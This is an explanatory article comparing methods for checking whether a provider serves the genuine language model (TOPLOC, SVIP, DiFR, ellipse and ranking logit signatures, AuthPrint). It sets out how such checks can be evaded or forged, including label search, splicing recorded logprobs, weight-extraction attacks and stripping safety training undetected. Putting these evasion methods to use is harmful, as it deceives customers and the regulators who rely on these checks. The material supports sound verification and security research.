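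### TOPLOC: comparing the largest activations

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares activations from the model's last layer. Once every 32 tokens, the provider picks the 128 largest of these activations (out of 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B) and sends a compressed record of their positions and values. The verifier replays the text, finds the 128 largest activations in its own run and checks them against the record. The record is a locality-sensitive hash, so similar inputs give similar results. A cryptographic hash would not work here, because the slightest rounding difference changes it completely.

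Rounding affects large activations less than small ones. A small activation is often what remains after large numbers have cancelled out, and much of it may be rounding error. Ong and colleagues measured this by comparing the exponents of activations in the generating run and the replay. Floating point writes a number as a mantissa multiplied by a power of two, so 6 is 1.5 × 2², with exponent 2. At the 2,048th token of 2,000 answers from Llama 3.1 8B, the exponents agreed for 99.5% of the 128 largest activations, compared with 91.5% of all 4,096.

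The compression uses a polynomial. Suppose the provider's two largest activations are 3 at position 5 and 7 at position 9. The line P(x) = x − 2 passes through both points, so the provider can send its two coefficients, 1 and −2, and leave out the positions. If the verifier's largest activations are also at positions 5 and 9, then P gives 3 and 7 there, which should be close to the verifier's values. If the provider ran another model, the verifier's largest activations will probably be at other positions, such as 2 and 11. P gives 0 and 9 there, which have no relation to the verifier's values. TOPLOC does the same with 128 points, using whole-number arithmetic to avoid further rounding. The record takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, whereas the full activations would take 262 kilobytes.

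TOPLOC rejects an answer if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ. It also compares the mantissas of the values whose exponents agree, and rejects the answer if their mean difference is above 10 or their median difference is above 8, counted in steps of the last binary digit.

Ong and colleagues tested honest runs of three models (Llama 3.1 8B, INTELLECT-1 and Gemma 2 9B) on two types of GPU and with three versions of the attention code. At most 28 of the 128 exponents disagreed, few enough for TOPLOC to accept every run. When the provider ran a different model, at least 125 disagreed. TOPLOC also detected hidden system prompts. Even a short instruction to praise tacos in every answer produced at least 67 mismatches, even though the weights were genuine.

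Ong and colleagues report 100% accuracy. They chose the thresholds after looking at error statistics from the same experiments, so the absence of errors is partly a result of that choice. But the gap between 28 and 67 mismatches is wide, and any threshold inside it would have given the same result for models and prompts.

Lower precision is harder to detect, and it is one of the most tempting ways for a provider to save money. TOPLOC detected when providers ran a model in bf16 while claiming 32-bit precision, as long as the verifier itself used 32 bits. Ong and colleagues found only a small margin between 8-bit and bf16, and they think that distinguishing them reliably may require the provider and verifier to use the same hardware and attention code.

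*INTELLECT-2* used TOPLOC to check work from untrusted computers, rewarding valid batches and penalising invalid ones. It also suggests checking a random sample of batches, since a provider who can't tell which ones will be checked has a reason to be honest on all of them. If a verifier checks 5% of batches at random and always recognises a bad one, a provider who cheats on 100 batches goes undetected with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

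### SVIP: a test with a secret

TOPLOC requires the verifier to run the whole model, which an ordinary customer can't do. In *SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024), a platform that connects customers with providers prepares the check in advance by training several small networks for each language model. The customer can then run the check without the weights or a large GPU.

The provider runs the requested model on the prompt, then passes the last layer's activations through one of the small networks, which reduces them to 1,024 numbers, or about 4 kilobytes per prompt. From these numbers, a second network on the customer's side predicts a label, which is a list of 128 numbers. A third network computes the correct label from the prompt and a secret that only the customer and the platform know. The customer accepts the provider if

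‖predicted label − correct label‖ < η,

where the bars stand for ordinary distance and η is the threshold. The platform trains the first two networks only on the genuine model's activations, so they should predict badly from another model's. The measurement covers how the model read the prompt and not how it wrote the answer.

Sun and colleagues set η at the 95th percentile of the distances that the genuine model produces, deliberately accepting about 5% false rejects. They tested the check on 10,000 new prompts, each with 30 random secrets. For five models with 13 to 70 billion parameters, it wrongly rejected between 3.0% and 4.4% of honest responses. They then replaced each model with each of six smaller ones. The highest false-accept rate was 2.44%, when Vicuna 7B replaced Llama 2 13B. When the substitutes replaced GPT-NeoX-20B, all six rates rounded to zero. The six substitutes were all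 much smaller models, so these rates don't show how often the check would accept a quantised or fine-tuned copy of the requested model.

A customer can reduce both kinds of error by combining several prompts. If each check errs less than 5% of the time and the errors are independent, 30 prompts bring both error rates below 1 in 100,000. In one example, Sun and colleagues calculate a combined false-reject rate of 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁹. Such a number holds only if the errors are independent, which they are not if, for instance, an honest provider's hardware shifts every measurement in the same direction.

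SVIP needs the secret because a provider could otherwise work out the correct label from the prompt and search directly for 1,024 numbers that lead to it, without running any language model. Sun and colleagues report that this succeeded 99.90% of the time. With the secret, the provider receives only an encoded version of it and can no longer compute the label.

They also tested two attacks on the version with a secret. In one, the provider collects genuine results under a single secret and trains a small network to make a cheaper model's activations imitate them. For Llama 2 13B, this passed less than half the time with up to 400 collected prompts. The same was true for Llama 3.1 70B with up to 600 to 800 prompts, depending on the cheaper model. In the other attack, the provider poses as a customer to collect pairs of secrets and their encoded versions, and learns to decode the secrets. This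 recovered no secrets with 10,000 pairs, 12% to 40% of them with 200,000, and 60% to 92% with a million.

The proposed defence is to change the secret every 400 to 600 prompts and retrain the small networks after 200,000 secrets. Sun and colleagues estimate that the protocol can then handle 80 to 120 million prompts between retrainings. They count the protocol as secure as long as attacks succeed less than half the time, which is a lenient standard. Ong and colleagues also object that customers must trust a third party to do the retraining.

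### DiFR: comparing tokens and compressed activations

*DiFR* proposes two replay checks, one that needs only the provider's text and one that uses activations. The first, Token-DiFR, takes advantage of the way software chooses tokens at random. Most serving programs add a random number to each logit and take the token with the highest total,

z(i) = logit(i) + T · g(i).

Here g(i) is the random number for token i, and the temperature T controls how much randomness enters the choice. The numbers g(i) come from a seed, so a verifier who knows the seed can reproduce them and predict which token the provider should have chosen. The score for each token is

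δ = z(verifier's token) − z(provider's token).

In the toy model, the logits for "Paris", "London" and "Rome" were 3, 1 and 0. If T is 1 and the seed gives the random numbers 0.2, 2.1 and −0.5, the totals are 3.2, 3.1 and −0.5, so the verifier expects "Paris". If the provider returned "Paris", δ is zero. "London" would score 0.1, which a small numerical difference could explain, but "Rome" would score 3.7. Token-DiFR caps extreme scores and averages the results over many tokens.

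The provider doesn't have to send or store anything extra, but it must disclose its sampling method and let the customer set the seed. The seed adds a great deal of information. Model Equality Testing compares texts without a shared seed, and when Cai and colleagues applied it to quantised copies of smaller models, it usually flagged them about 5% of the time, the same rate at which it was set to flag unaltered models.

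Even with a seed, most tokens are uninformative. The provider's token and the verifier's usually agree more than 98% of the time on honest runs, and they still agree 92% or 93% of the time when the provider runs a 4-bit copy. The evidence therefore builds up slowly, as the table shows for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models in the experiments. The table covers a 4-bit copy of the weights and an 8-bit cache, which leaves the weights unchanged but uses less memory to store results for earlier tokens. AUC is the probability that a random dishonest batch scores higher than a random honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The strict columns count only thresholds that reject fewer than 1% of honest batches.

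| Tokens in the batch | 4-bit weights, AUC | 4-bit weights, strict | 8-bit cache, AUC | 8-bit cache, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.792 | 0.832 | 0.537 |
| 300 | 0.999 | 0.977 | 0.922 | 0.587 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.718 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.930 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

*DiFR* reports an AUC above 0.999 for detecting 4-bit weights within 300 tokens, but this figure was not measured under the strict limit on false rejects. Under that limit, a verifier should expect to need about 1,000 tokens, and even 10,000 tokens were not enough to detect a temperature increase from 1.0 to 1.1.

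Activation-DiFR needs far fewer tokens. The provider computes f = Pa, where a is its vector of activations and P is a random matrix with only a few rows, and sends f to the verifier. The verifier multiplies the replayed activations by the same matrix and measures the distance between the two results. Random projections roughly preserve distances, so the verifier can compare a few numbers instead of thousands. For example, if P has the single row (0.6, 0.8), the activations (1, 1) become 1.4. A replay that gives (1.01, 0.99) because of rounding becomes 1.398, which is 0.002 away. Another model's activations of (2, −1) become 0.4, which is 1.0 away.

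For Qwen3-30B-A3B, four tokens were enough to separate 4-bit weights perfectly under the strict limit, and 16 tokens were nearly enough for the 8-bit cache. The provider must send much more data when the verifier uses a different type of GPU. Reaching an AUC of 0.9999 on the 8-bit cache took 0.375 bytes per token when the GPUs were the same type and 30 bytes when they were different. TOPLOC's measurements needed 0.75 and 54 bytes, respectively. They worked here with a classifier fitted to each model, which suggests that TOPLOC's difficulty with low precision comes from using one set of thresholds for every model.

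Activations show only that the genuine model could have processed the text, not how the provider chose the tokens. A provider can choose tokens incorrectly by accident. In 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a bug in its service had kept the most likely tokens from being chosen, and that nobody had noticed for weeks. Some English prompts got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters. An activation check would probably have missed this bug, whereas Token-DiFR is designed to catch such errors.

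### Choosing the threshold

A verifier can set the threshold from honest runs, as IRIS does, but those runs must cover every condition that counts as acceptable. With the threshold at the 99th percentile of their scores, about 1% of honest runs will fail, as long as future ones resemble those recorded. The verifier then runs known substitutes to see how many pass. (The terminology differs between papers. In *DiFR*, a "false positive" is an honest provider that fails the check, while for Sun and colleagues it is a wrong model that passes.)

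Deciding which conditions are acceptable can matter more than choosing the percentile. In the *DiFR* experiments, Hugging Face's software ran Qwen3-30B-A3B with unmodified weights at full precision, yet its average score against the reference was 0.06, compared with 0.05 for the 4-bit copy. (Both figures leave out the small share of tokens that the verifier's own settings would have excluded.) No threshold on that average could accept the Hugging Face runs and reject the 4-bit copy. *DiFR* left those runs out of its main results for this model, arguing that users must decide whether such differences are acceptable. That is reasonable, but it means the published error rates apply only to providers whose software resembles the reference.

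*DiFR* also recommends a simpler method, in which the verifier chooses a small alteration it is willing to tolerate, such as an 8-bit cache, and rejects anything that deviates further. This gives the threshold a clear meaning, but it also lets through any other change with an equally small effect on the score.

*DiFR*'s audit of Llama 3.1 8B providers, mentioned earlier, also used known alterations as points of comparison. It set the temperature to zero, which removes the randomness and so the need for a seed. It then compared each provider's score with those of local copies at four levels of precision. Groq scored between the full-precision copy and the one with an 8-bit cache. Silicon Flow, which advertised 8-bit precision, scored close to the 8-bit copy. Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more, but both used an older conversation template, which probably explains much of the difference.

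### What zero errors can prove

Suppose a check accepts a wrong model with probability p, and nobody knows p. The chance of seeing no false accepts in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Any value of p for which this chance is below 5% is hard to believe, so the upper limit with 95% confidence is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is approximately p = 3/n.

If a check makes no errors in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. With no errors in 100 trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. A verifier who wants to claim a rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence needs about 3,000 trials without an error.

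The same rule applies to false rejects. The hardware tests for TOPLOC used 400 prompts, with 17 measurements for each answer. Measurements from the same answer are not independent, because an unusual prompt can disturb all 17. If each prompt counts as one trial, zero false rejects is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.75%, a good result but much weaker than "100% accuracy" suggests.

Comparing models in pairs makes the number of trials look larger still. Among k models there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so 20 models give 190 scores. If none is a false accept, the formula suggests an upper limit of 1.6%, but each model appears in 19 pairs, so one unusual model can affect 19 scores. Counting the 20 models as the trials gives a limit of about 14%. The 141 unrelated pairs that Zhu and colleagues used to test independence likewise came from only 21 models.

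Thousands of prompts may show that TOPLOC almost never mistakes Llama 3.1 8B for Gemma 2 9B, but we learn little from them about models outside the experiment. Ong and colleagues used four models, so each one had at most three substitutes. Even if they had drawn those three at random from all the models a provider might use, zero false accepts would leave a 95% upper limit of 63% on the false-accept rate. (This is the exact figure, because the approximation 3/n fails for such small numbers.) The very large distances between the tested models are better evidence than the absence of errors, because they suggest that an unrelated model is unlikely to come close by accident.

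### False alarms

Even a low false-reject rate produces regular false alarms when a verifier runs many checks. At a rate of 0.1%, a verifier that makes 1,000 checks a day of honest providers will raise about one false alarm daily. SVIP's single-prompt rates of 3.0% to 4.4% would produce 30 to 44 a day.

The share of alarms that are correct depends on how common model substitution is. Suppose a verifier detects every substitution but also raises a false alarm on one in 1,000 checks of the genuine model. If one check in 10,000 involves a substituted model, then 1,000 checks a day will produce about one true alarm and ten false ones every ten days, so only about 9% of alarms are correct. If one check in ten involves a substituted model, more than 99% of alarms are correct.

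Repeating a failed check helps if the failure was due to chance. If each check has a false-reject rate of 0.1% and the checks are independent, an honest provider will fail two in a row once in a million cases, or roughly once in three years at 1,000 cases a day. But a provider whose GPUs were missing from the calibration runs may fail every time, and repeating the check makes the false accusation look more certain. A sensible verifier would ask about the provider's hardware and software before accusing it.

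Customers may also benefit from false alarms, for example if a failed check earns them a refund. Ong and colleagues warn that a customer could search for prompts that cause unusually large rounding errors, so that an honest provider fails the check. They leave this problem open.

### Accidental matches and deliberate ones

All of these rates depend on who chose the wrong models. Researchers usually test whatever models are available, none of which was built to pass the check, so the resulting false-accept rates describe accidental matches and cover only levels 1 and 2. They do not predict how often someone who is trying to pass will succeed, because that person can try many methods and keep the one that works.

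In SVIP's tests, random numbers in place of Llama 2 13B's activations passed about 2% of the time, while numbers that an attacker had searched for passed 99.90% of the time in the version without a secret. The later attacks on the version with a secret provide evidence about imitation without the genuine weights (level 3), but they cover only the attacks that SVIP's designers thought of. For TOPLOC, Ong and colleagues consider it unlikely that a smaller model could reproduce a larger one's last-layer activations, since it would have to be about as capable. They did not test this, and they allow that a smaller model might manage it if the large model were under-trained.

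*DiFR* tested one deliberate attempt at evasion, in which a provider runs a quantised copy and adjusts the temperature to defeat a simple check that uses no seed. This check measures the average improbability of the provider's tokens under the genuine model. When the temperature was adjusted to bring that average to the expected value, detection fell almost to chance. Token-DiFR still detected the quantised copies, because matching the average does not make the individual tokens match those the genuine model would generate with the same seed.

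None of these experiments covers a provider at level 4, who can run the genuine model separately to compute the activations the verifier expects. The temperature-zero audit is even easier for such a provider to evade, because the provider could use the genuine model only for requests at temperature zero, which few ordinary customers send.

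## How hard a measurement is to forge: the ellipse signature of language models

For most identity checks, the only evidence about forgery is that a few attacks, usually devised by the check's own designers, failed. The ellipse signature check uses a geometric constraint on the logits of almost every current language model. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2026) goes further by estimating what an outsider would have to do to imitate this signature and how much that would cost.

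### From a sphere to an ellipsoid

Just before a language model computes its logits, it normalises its activations, which means rescaling them to a standard size. If x is the list of d activations, the simplest kind of normalisation divides x by its length:

x̂ = x/‖x‖, where ‖x‖ = √(x₁² + x₂² + … + x_d²).

The result always has length 1, so it lies on a sphere of radius 1. The model then multiplies each entry by a fixed number, adds another fixed number, and multiplies the resulting vector by an output matrix W, which has one row per token. If γ and β are the two lists of fixed numbers and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, then

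logits = W(γ ⊙ x̂ + β).

Multiplying by γ and W stretches and rotates the sphere into an ellipsoid, and adding β shifts it. Since W, γ and β are fixed after training, all the model's logits lie on one ellipsoid. Another model has different final weights and therefore a different ellipsoid.

A new toy model has two activations and three tokens, and every entry of γ is 1 and every entry of β is 0. The rows of W are (3, 0) for "Paris", (0, 1) for "London" and (−3, −1) for "Rome". If the earlier layers produce x = (3, 4), whose length is 5, then x̂ = (0.6, 0.8) and the logits are 1.8, 0.8 and −2.6.

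A customer can see logprobs at best, not logits. To compute logprobs, the model subtracts the same number from every logit. In this example the number is 2.122, so the logprobs are −0.322, −1.322 and −4.722. The verifier doesn't know this number but can cancel it by centring, which means subtracting the average logprob from each logprob. The average here is −2.122, so centring gives back the original logits, 1.8, 0.8 and −2.6. In general, centring gives the logits minus their average. These centred logits also lie on an ellipsoid, because subtracting the average is a linear operation.

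The verifier then reverses the last layer:

x̂ = (W_c⁺ ℓ − β)/γ.

Here ℓ is the list of centred logprobs, W_c is the output matrix after the same centring, and W_c⁺ is its pseudoinverse, which undoes multiplication by W_c. The division by γ is entry by entry. The verifier accepts the output if the length of x̂ is within some tolerance of 1.

In the toy model, the first two logits are the entries of x̂ multiplied by 3 and 1 respectively, so the verifier divides them by the same numbers. The point (1.8, 0.8) becomes (0.6, 0.8), whose length is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, so it passes. The point (1.8, 0.6) becomes (0.6, 0.6), whose length is √0.72 ≈ 0.85, so it fails.

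Real models add a tiny constant during normalisation to avoid dividing by zero, which makes the length slightly less than 1. The effect shrinks as models grow. Lengths fell as low as about 0.99 in a model with a million parameters, but stayed within about 0.00002 of 1 in Llama 3 8B.

The check also avoids most of the numerical noise that complicates other measurements. Rounding errors in the earlier layers can change x̂, but they can't move it off the sphere, because normalisation comes afterwards. Errors in the last layer or in the reported logprobs do affect the check, and reversing the layer can magnify them. If W scaled one direction by 0.01, an error of 0.001 in that direction would become 0.1.

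### The test on open models

Finlayson and colleagues generated logprobs with four open-weight models: Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 8B and gpt-oss-20b. They added a fifth set from Olmo 2's second-to-last checkpoint (a copy saved during training). Most of these models have different vocabularies, so the researchers used the tokens shared by all of them to translate each model's outputs into every other model's output space, keeping the shared tokens' probabilities as close to the original as possible. They then reversed each model's last layer and measured how far the lengths of the resulting vectors were from 1.

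The model that generated the outputs was always the closest by several orders of magnitude, even for the two neighbouring Olmo checkpoints. A verifier needs only one generation step, provided that it includes the logprobs of the whole vocabulary.

These results are average distances for five models, with no threshold or error rates. The translation was designed to preserve probabilities, not to land on the target's ellipsoid, so the experiment shows that other models' outputs don't fall on it by accident. To find out whether someone could put them there on purpose, Finlayson and colleagues examined the resources needed for the best attack they knew.

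### Why the older linear signature is easy to forge

An earlier signature used a weaker constraint, described in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024). Models have far more tokens than activations in the last layer. For example, Google's Gemma has 256,000 tokens and 2,048 activations. The logits are weighted sums of the columns of W, one column per activation, so they occupy only a d-dimensional slice of the space of all possible logits. *A Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (Yang and Wu, 2024) uses this slice to identify a model, and the developer needs to keep only the last layer's weights as a reference.

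Suppose a model has one activation and three tokens with weights 2, 1 and −3. Every output is then a multiple of (2, 1, −3). Someone who has seen one output, such as (2, 1, −3), can double it to get (4, 2, −6), which also passes the linear check. With d activations, someone who has seen any d linearly independent outputs can produce every vector that passes the check by taking weighted sums of them.

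The ellipse check would reject (4, 2, −6), because a single normalised activation can only be 1 or −1. It also rejects most weighted sums of genuine outputs. In the toy model with stretches 3 and 1, the points (1.8, 0.8) and (3, 0) are both genuine. Their average is (2.4, 0.4), which becomes (0.8, 0.4) when the verifier reverses the layer. That point has length 0.89 instead of the required 1.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta estimated in 2024 that recovering the slice would cost less than $1,000 for OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, or about $2,700 with a method that works even when the API's answers vary between runs. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the output matrices of two smaller OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20, apart from a linear transformation that their method could not determine. The cheap attacks relied on APIs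 that returned some logprobs and let customers adjust the scores of chosen tokens. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response.

### What it costs to recover the ellipsoid

The obvious way to forge the ellipse signature is to collect genuine outputs, fit an ellipsoid to them and choose new points on it. In two dimensions, the curve has the equation

Ax₁² + Bx₁x₂ + Cx₂² + Dx₁ + Ex₂ = 1.

It has five unknown coefficients, so an attacker needs five points. In d dimensions, there are d(d + 1)/2 products of two coordinates and d single coordinates, so the number of points is

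d(d + 1)/2 + d = d(d + 3)/2.

For Llama 3 8B, where d is 4,096, this comes to 8,394,752 outputs. The linear signature needs only 4,096.

APIs that return logprobs usually return only a few at a time, so the number of queries per output also grows in proportion to d. The attacker needs a different prompt for each output, and prompts must get slightly longer as the attacker runs out of short ones. The total cost therefore grows roughly as d³ log d, a little faster than the cube of d. Finlayson and colleagues calculated these prices from OpenAI's rates in September 2025:

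| Model | d | Outputs needed | Price of the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1,180,415 | $1,056 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 4,650 (upper estimate) | 10,813,574 | $150,699 |
| Llama 3 70B, at gpt-4-turbo's rates | 8,192 | 33,558,527 | $16,487,421 |

(The table's sample counts use d − 1 instead of d in the formula, which changes them by less than 1%.)

The last price is hypothetical, since anyone can download Llama 3 70B and read its last layer for free. Increasing d from 4,650 to 8,192 raises the price by a factor of about 5.5, and gpt-4-turbo's higher price per token raises it by another factor of 20. At gpt-3.5-turbo's rates, the same attack would cost about $820,000, which a competitor or a government could afford.

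Computing time is a bigger obstacle than the price. Fitting the ellipsoid means solving on the order of d² equations with as many unknowns, and the usual methods take time proportional to the cube of that number, or d⁶. Doubling d therefore multiplies the time by 64. Memory grows as d⁴, and when d is 4,096, the table of coefficients alone would take about 560 terabytes at eight bytes per entry.

Finlayson and colleagues timed the fitting on 64 processors for dimensions from 8 to 256 and extrapolated to larger models. They estimated 4 years for babbage-002, 254 years for a Llama model with about 8 billion parameters and 16,167 years for Llama 3 70B. They warn against taking these numbers literally, and the last one extrapolates the running time about a billionfold. The estimate for babbage-002 seems to assume a d of 2,048. The price table uses 1,536, for which the same curve gives eight or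 nine months.

An attacker with 64,000 processors might also finish sooner, in about three months instead of 254 years if the work divided perfectly. It probably would not divide that well, since Finlayson and colleagues found that fitting large models took too much memory for GPUs and that approximate methods made the fit inaccurate.

They did recover a close approximation of the ellipsoid of a language model with a million parameters and 64 activations, but small errors remained even with about 40,000 outputs, almost 20 times the theoretical minimum. They measured these errors by comparing the ellipsoid's recovered parameters with the true ones, which doesn't show how well forged outputs would pass the check. Still, the errors suggest that the prices in the table are too low for an attacker who needs a precise fit.

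### Comparison with a message authentication code

Finlayson and colleagues compare the signature to a message authentication code (MAC), a standard cryptographic tool. The sender computes a short tag from the message and a secret key shared with the receiver, then sends the message and tag together. The receiver recomputes the tag and accepts the message if the two tags match. In the ellipse scheme, the ellipsoid is the key and the logprobs are the message. The logprobs' position on the ellipsoid serves as the tag, so no separate tag is sent.

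A MAC is unforgeable if nobody without the key can feasibly produce a valid tag for a new message, even after seeing valid tags for many other messages. The ellipse signature does not meet this standard, so Finlayson and colleagues call it "forgery-resistant" instead.

Lengthening the key adds much less protection to an ellipse signature than to a MAC. If the best attack on a MAC is to guess the key, each extra bit doubles the attacker's work, so going from 128 to 256 bits multiplies it by 2¹²⁸. Doubling the model's width, d, multiplies the work of fitting an ellipsoid by only 64. Cryptographers consider this polynomial growth too slow to be secure. A developer also can't lengthen the key without building a wider model, which costs more to run.

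A better attack may also exist. The estimates of 254 and 16,167 years are for the best method Finlayson and colleagues know, and someone could possibly find new points on the ellipsoid quickly without fitting it. The researchers show that in the worst case an attacker needs on the order of d² outputs to find even one new point, because many ellipsoids pass through any smaller set. But real models may be easier to forge. For example, if a developer fine-tunes a public model and leaves its last layer unchanged, anyone can compute the ellipsoid from the public weights.

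If a model has no offset β, a forger can produce an output that passes without fitting the ellipsoid. The ellipsoid is then symmetric about the origin, so reversing all the signs of a genuine output gives another point that passes. In the toy model, (−1.8, −0.8) passes because (1.8, 0.8) does. The forged output is useless as an answer because it makes the least likely token the most likely, but it meets the formal definition of a forgery.

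Another problem is that the verifier needs the key, and anyone who can check the signature can also forge it. A provider therefore has to trust every verifier not to misuse or leak the last layer, which holds about a billion numbers in Llama 3 70B. For an open-weight model, the key is already public. Digital signatures avoid this problem by using a private key for signing and a public key for checking. The ellipse "signature" lacks this separation, so in that sense it isn't a signature.

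### Splicing genuine outputs together

A forger may not need to produce new points on the ellipsoid, because the check examines each token's logprobs separately and doesn't depend on the prompt, the date or the token's position in the text. Finlayson and colleagues point out that someone could save genuine outputs from many conversations and reorder them so that their most likely tokens spell out a text that the model never wrote but that passes the check at every position.

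This attack needs neither the weights nor a fitted ellipsoid. A text of 500 tokens requires at most 500 recorded outputs, while fitting the ellipsoid of a large model requires millions. A forger would want several recordings of each common word, because identical logprobs at two places in a text would make a verifier suspicious.

Finlayson and colleagues suggest two defences. The first is to give the verifier access to a database of every output the provider has ever produced. This might be too expensive for a large service, and a dishonest provider could leave outputs out unless someone else keeps the records. The second relies on logprobs carrying a lot of information about the preceding text. Researchers have trained "inverters", models that reconstruct a prompt from logprobs. If the first half of an answer differs from what an inverter reconstructs using the second half's logprobs, someone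 has probably tampered with the answer. This defence is statistical, and Finlayson and colleagues do not test it against spliced text.

Splicing matters in the proposed legal scenario, where the law would require providers to deposit their ellipsoids with a trusted third party. If a user sued over a harmful answer and the provider denied producing it, the third party could check the logprobs against the provider's ellipsoid. But the user could have spliced the answer together from harmless ones, so a match would show only that each set of logprobs had come from the model at some point. A court would need one of the two defences, or a signed record of the whole conversation, to rely on the match.

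### A check on the last layer only

The formula for the check also shows what it leaves out. If we put the model's own centred logits into it, we get

(W_c⁺ W_c(γ ⊙ x̂ + β) − β)/γ = x̂,

and the length of x̂ is ‖x‖/‖x‖ = 1. This is true for any activations x except zero, so the length carries no information about x or about the layers that computed it. Any model with the same W, γ and β will pass.

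In the toy model, the activations were (3, 4), and the most likely token was "Paris". Suppose someone changes the earlier layers so that the same prompt produces (−4, 3). Normalisation gives (−0.8, 0.6), and the logits become −2.4, 0.6 and 1.8. The model now answers "Rome", but the normalised vector still has a length of exactly 1.

A provider could therefore remove a model's safety training without affecting the check, as long as it changed only the earlier layers. The two neighbouring Olmo checkpoints have different ellipsoids because ordinary training updates the last layer along with the others. Finlayson and colleagues expect quantised models to keep their signature, because developers generally leave the output matrix at full precision. They have not tested this, but if they are right, the ellipse check misses quantisation, which *DiFR*'s activation check can detect.

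Anyone with the last layer can easily forge the signature by choosing any vector of length 1 and applying W, γ and β to it. This takes one matrix multiplication and doesn't require the rest of the model. The forger can also choose the vector to favour a particular token. A provider at level 4 has these weights by definition, so the ellipse check offers no protection against such a provider, even if it doesn't use a relay.

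The signature is most useful at level 3, against someone imitating a closed model without its weights. The shadow APIs that sold GLM-4-9B as "GPT-5" are an example. If such a service had to return full logprobs, and the verifier had GPT-5's ellipsoid from OpenAI, the substitute model would almost certainly fail the check. The service could still pass by forwarding the verifier's queries to OpenAI.

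### Which APIs still return logprobs

The ellipse check needs logprobs for at least d tokens, which is thousands for most current models. With fewer, the verifier can check only against a projection of the ellipsoid. In the toy model, a verifier who learned only the first centred logit could reject a value of 3.5 but would have to accept anything from −3 to 3. The 20 logprobs that Cai and colleagues could get from OpenAI and DeepSeek in March 2025 are therefore far too few on their own.

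A customer can sometimes get more logprobs by repeating a query with different settings. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025 preprint) described OpenAI as the only major commercial provider that still gave access to logprobs, and then only for a few models and through workarounds. Cai and colleagues had counted more providers, but their count included companies that host open-weight models.

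Access seems to have shrunk further since then. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues wrote in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (June 2026) that it had become "increasingly rare", probably because providers want to prevent customers from extracting weights or hidden prompts. They did not name the APIs that still offer it, so the March 2025 count, though old, remains a better guide to individual providers. A regulator could require the provider to supply full logprobs for an audit instead of relying on the public API.

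Other settings can also interfere with the check. If a provider divides all the logits by a temperature of 2 before computing the logprobs, the genuine point (1.8, 0.8) becomes (0.9, 0.4), which has a length of 0.5. The verifier can correct for this as long as the temperature is constant.

### A signature made of rankings

Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues propose a signature that uses only the order in which a model ranks the tokens, from most to least likely, without their probabilities. Three tokens have six possible orders, but a model with one activation and weights 2, 1 and −3 can produce only two of them, first-second-third and the reverse. Larger models are far more restricted, since the number of possible orders grows much faster than the number a model can produce. To check a ranking, the verifier looks for activations that would produce it with the model's output matrix. If none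 exist, the ranking came from another model.

This signature is extremely sensitive to changes in the last layer. Finlayson and colleagues took 100 full rankings from a checkpoint of Pythia 70M, a small open model, and trained the model for one more step, which changed no weight by more than 0.000122. The updated model could not produce any of the 100 rankings.

They also prove that finding an output matrix that can produce a given set of rankings is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. In a small experiment, they tried to fit a matrix with 128 tokens and 64 activations to rankings from a hidden one. Three of five attempts to fit 48 rankings succeeded, but none of the three fitted matrices could produce any of 2,000 further rankings from the hidden matrix.

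The title of their paper calls the signature "unforgeable", but the proof covers less than the definition of an unforgeable MAC. NP-hardness describes only the worst case, and they acknowledge that the difficulty of typical cases is unknown. They also define forgery differently from the ellipse paper, where a forger succeeds by producing one new output that passes. In the ranking paper, the forger has to construct a whole output matrix that allows the same rankings as the original. Someone might be able to fake individual outputs without doing that, and Finlayson and colleagues say this remains an open question for both signatures.

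The verifier doesn't need the complete ranking. For one ranking from Olmo 3 8B, the top 2,481 tokens were enough to rule out the Instruct version of the same model, although finding this cutoff took about 30 minutes. Providers have a reason to limit the list, because full rankings let customers approximate the model's output matrix. Finlayson and colleagues suggest returning the top d tokens, which is enough to identify the model but reveals little about its weights. This is still about 200 times as many tokens as OpenAI returned in March 2025.

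Ranking signatures also depend only on the last layer, so a provider who changes the earlier layers will still pass the check, and so will anyone who has the output matrix.

### Keeping the secret with the verifier

In both signatures, the secret is part of the model, so a provider who holds the model knows the secret. *AuthPrint* (Yao and Juarez, 2025), a method for image generators, avoids this by letting the verifier choose a secret after the model is finished. Before deployment, the verifier collects many images from the genuine model and picks a random list of pixel positions, for example 32. The verifier then trains a separate network, the reconstructor, to take a whole image and output the values of those pixels.

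The reconstructor sees the pixels it has to report, so the task is possible for any image. But it has learned only from the genuine model's images, and its errors tend to increase on images with slightly different statistics. If r is the reconstructor's output for an image, f is the list of actual pixel values and l is the number of positions, the verifier computes

e = ‖r − f‖²/l

and accepts the image if e is below a threshold.

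Yao and Juarez assume a provider who has the genuine weights and knows how AuthPrint works, but doesn't know the chosen positions or the reconstructor. They tested an attack that makes small changes to a substitute model's images until they pass. The substitutes were four versions of StyleGAN2, a face generator, trained with different data or settings. Without the attack, AuthPrint rejected all the substitutes' images at a threshold that accepted 95% of genuine ones. The attack always succeeded against two detectors that used no secret, and never against AuthPrint.

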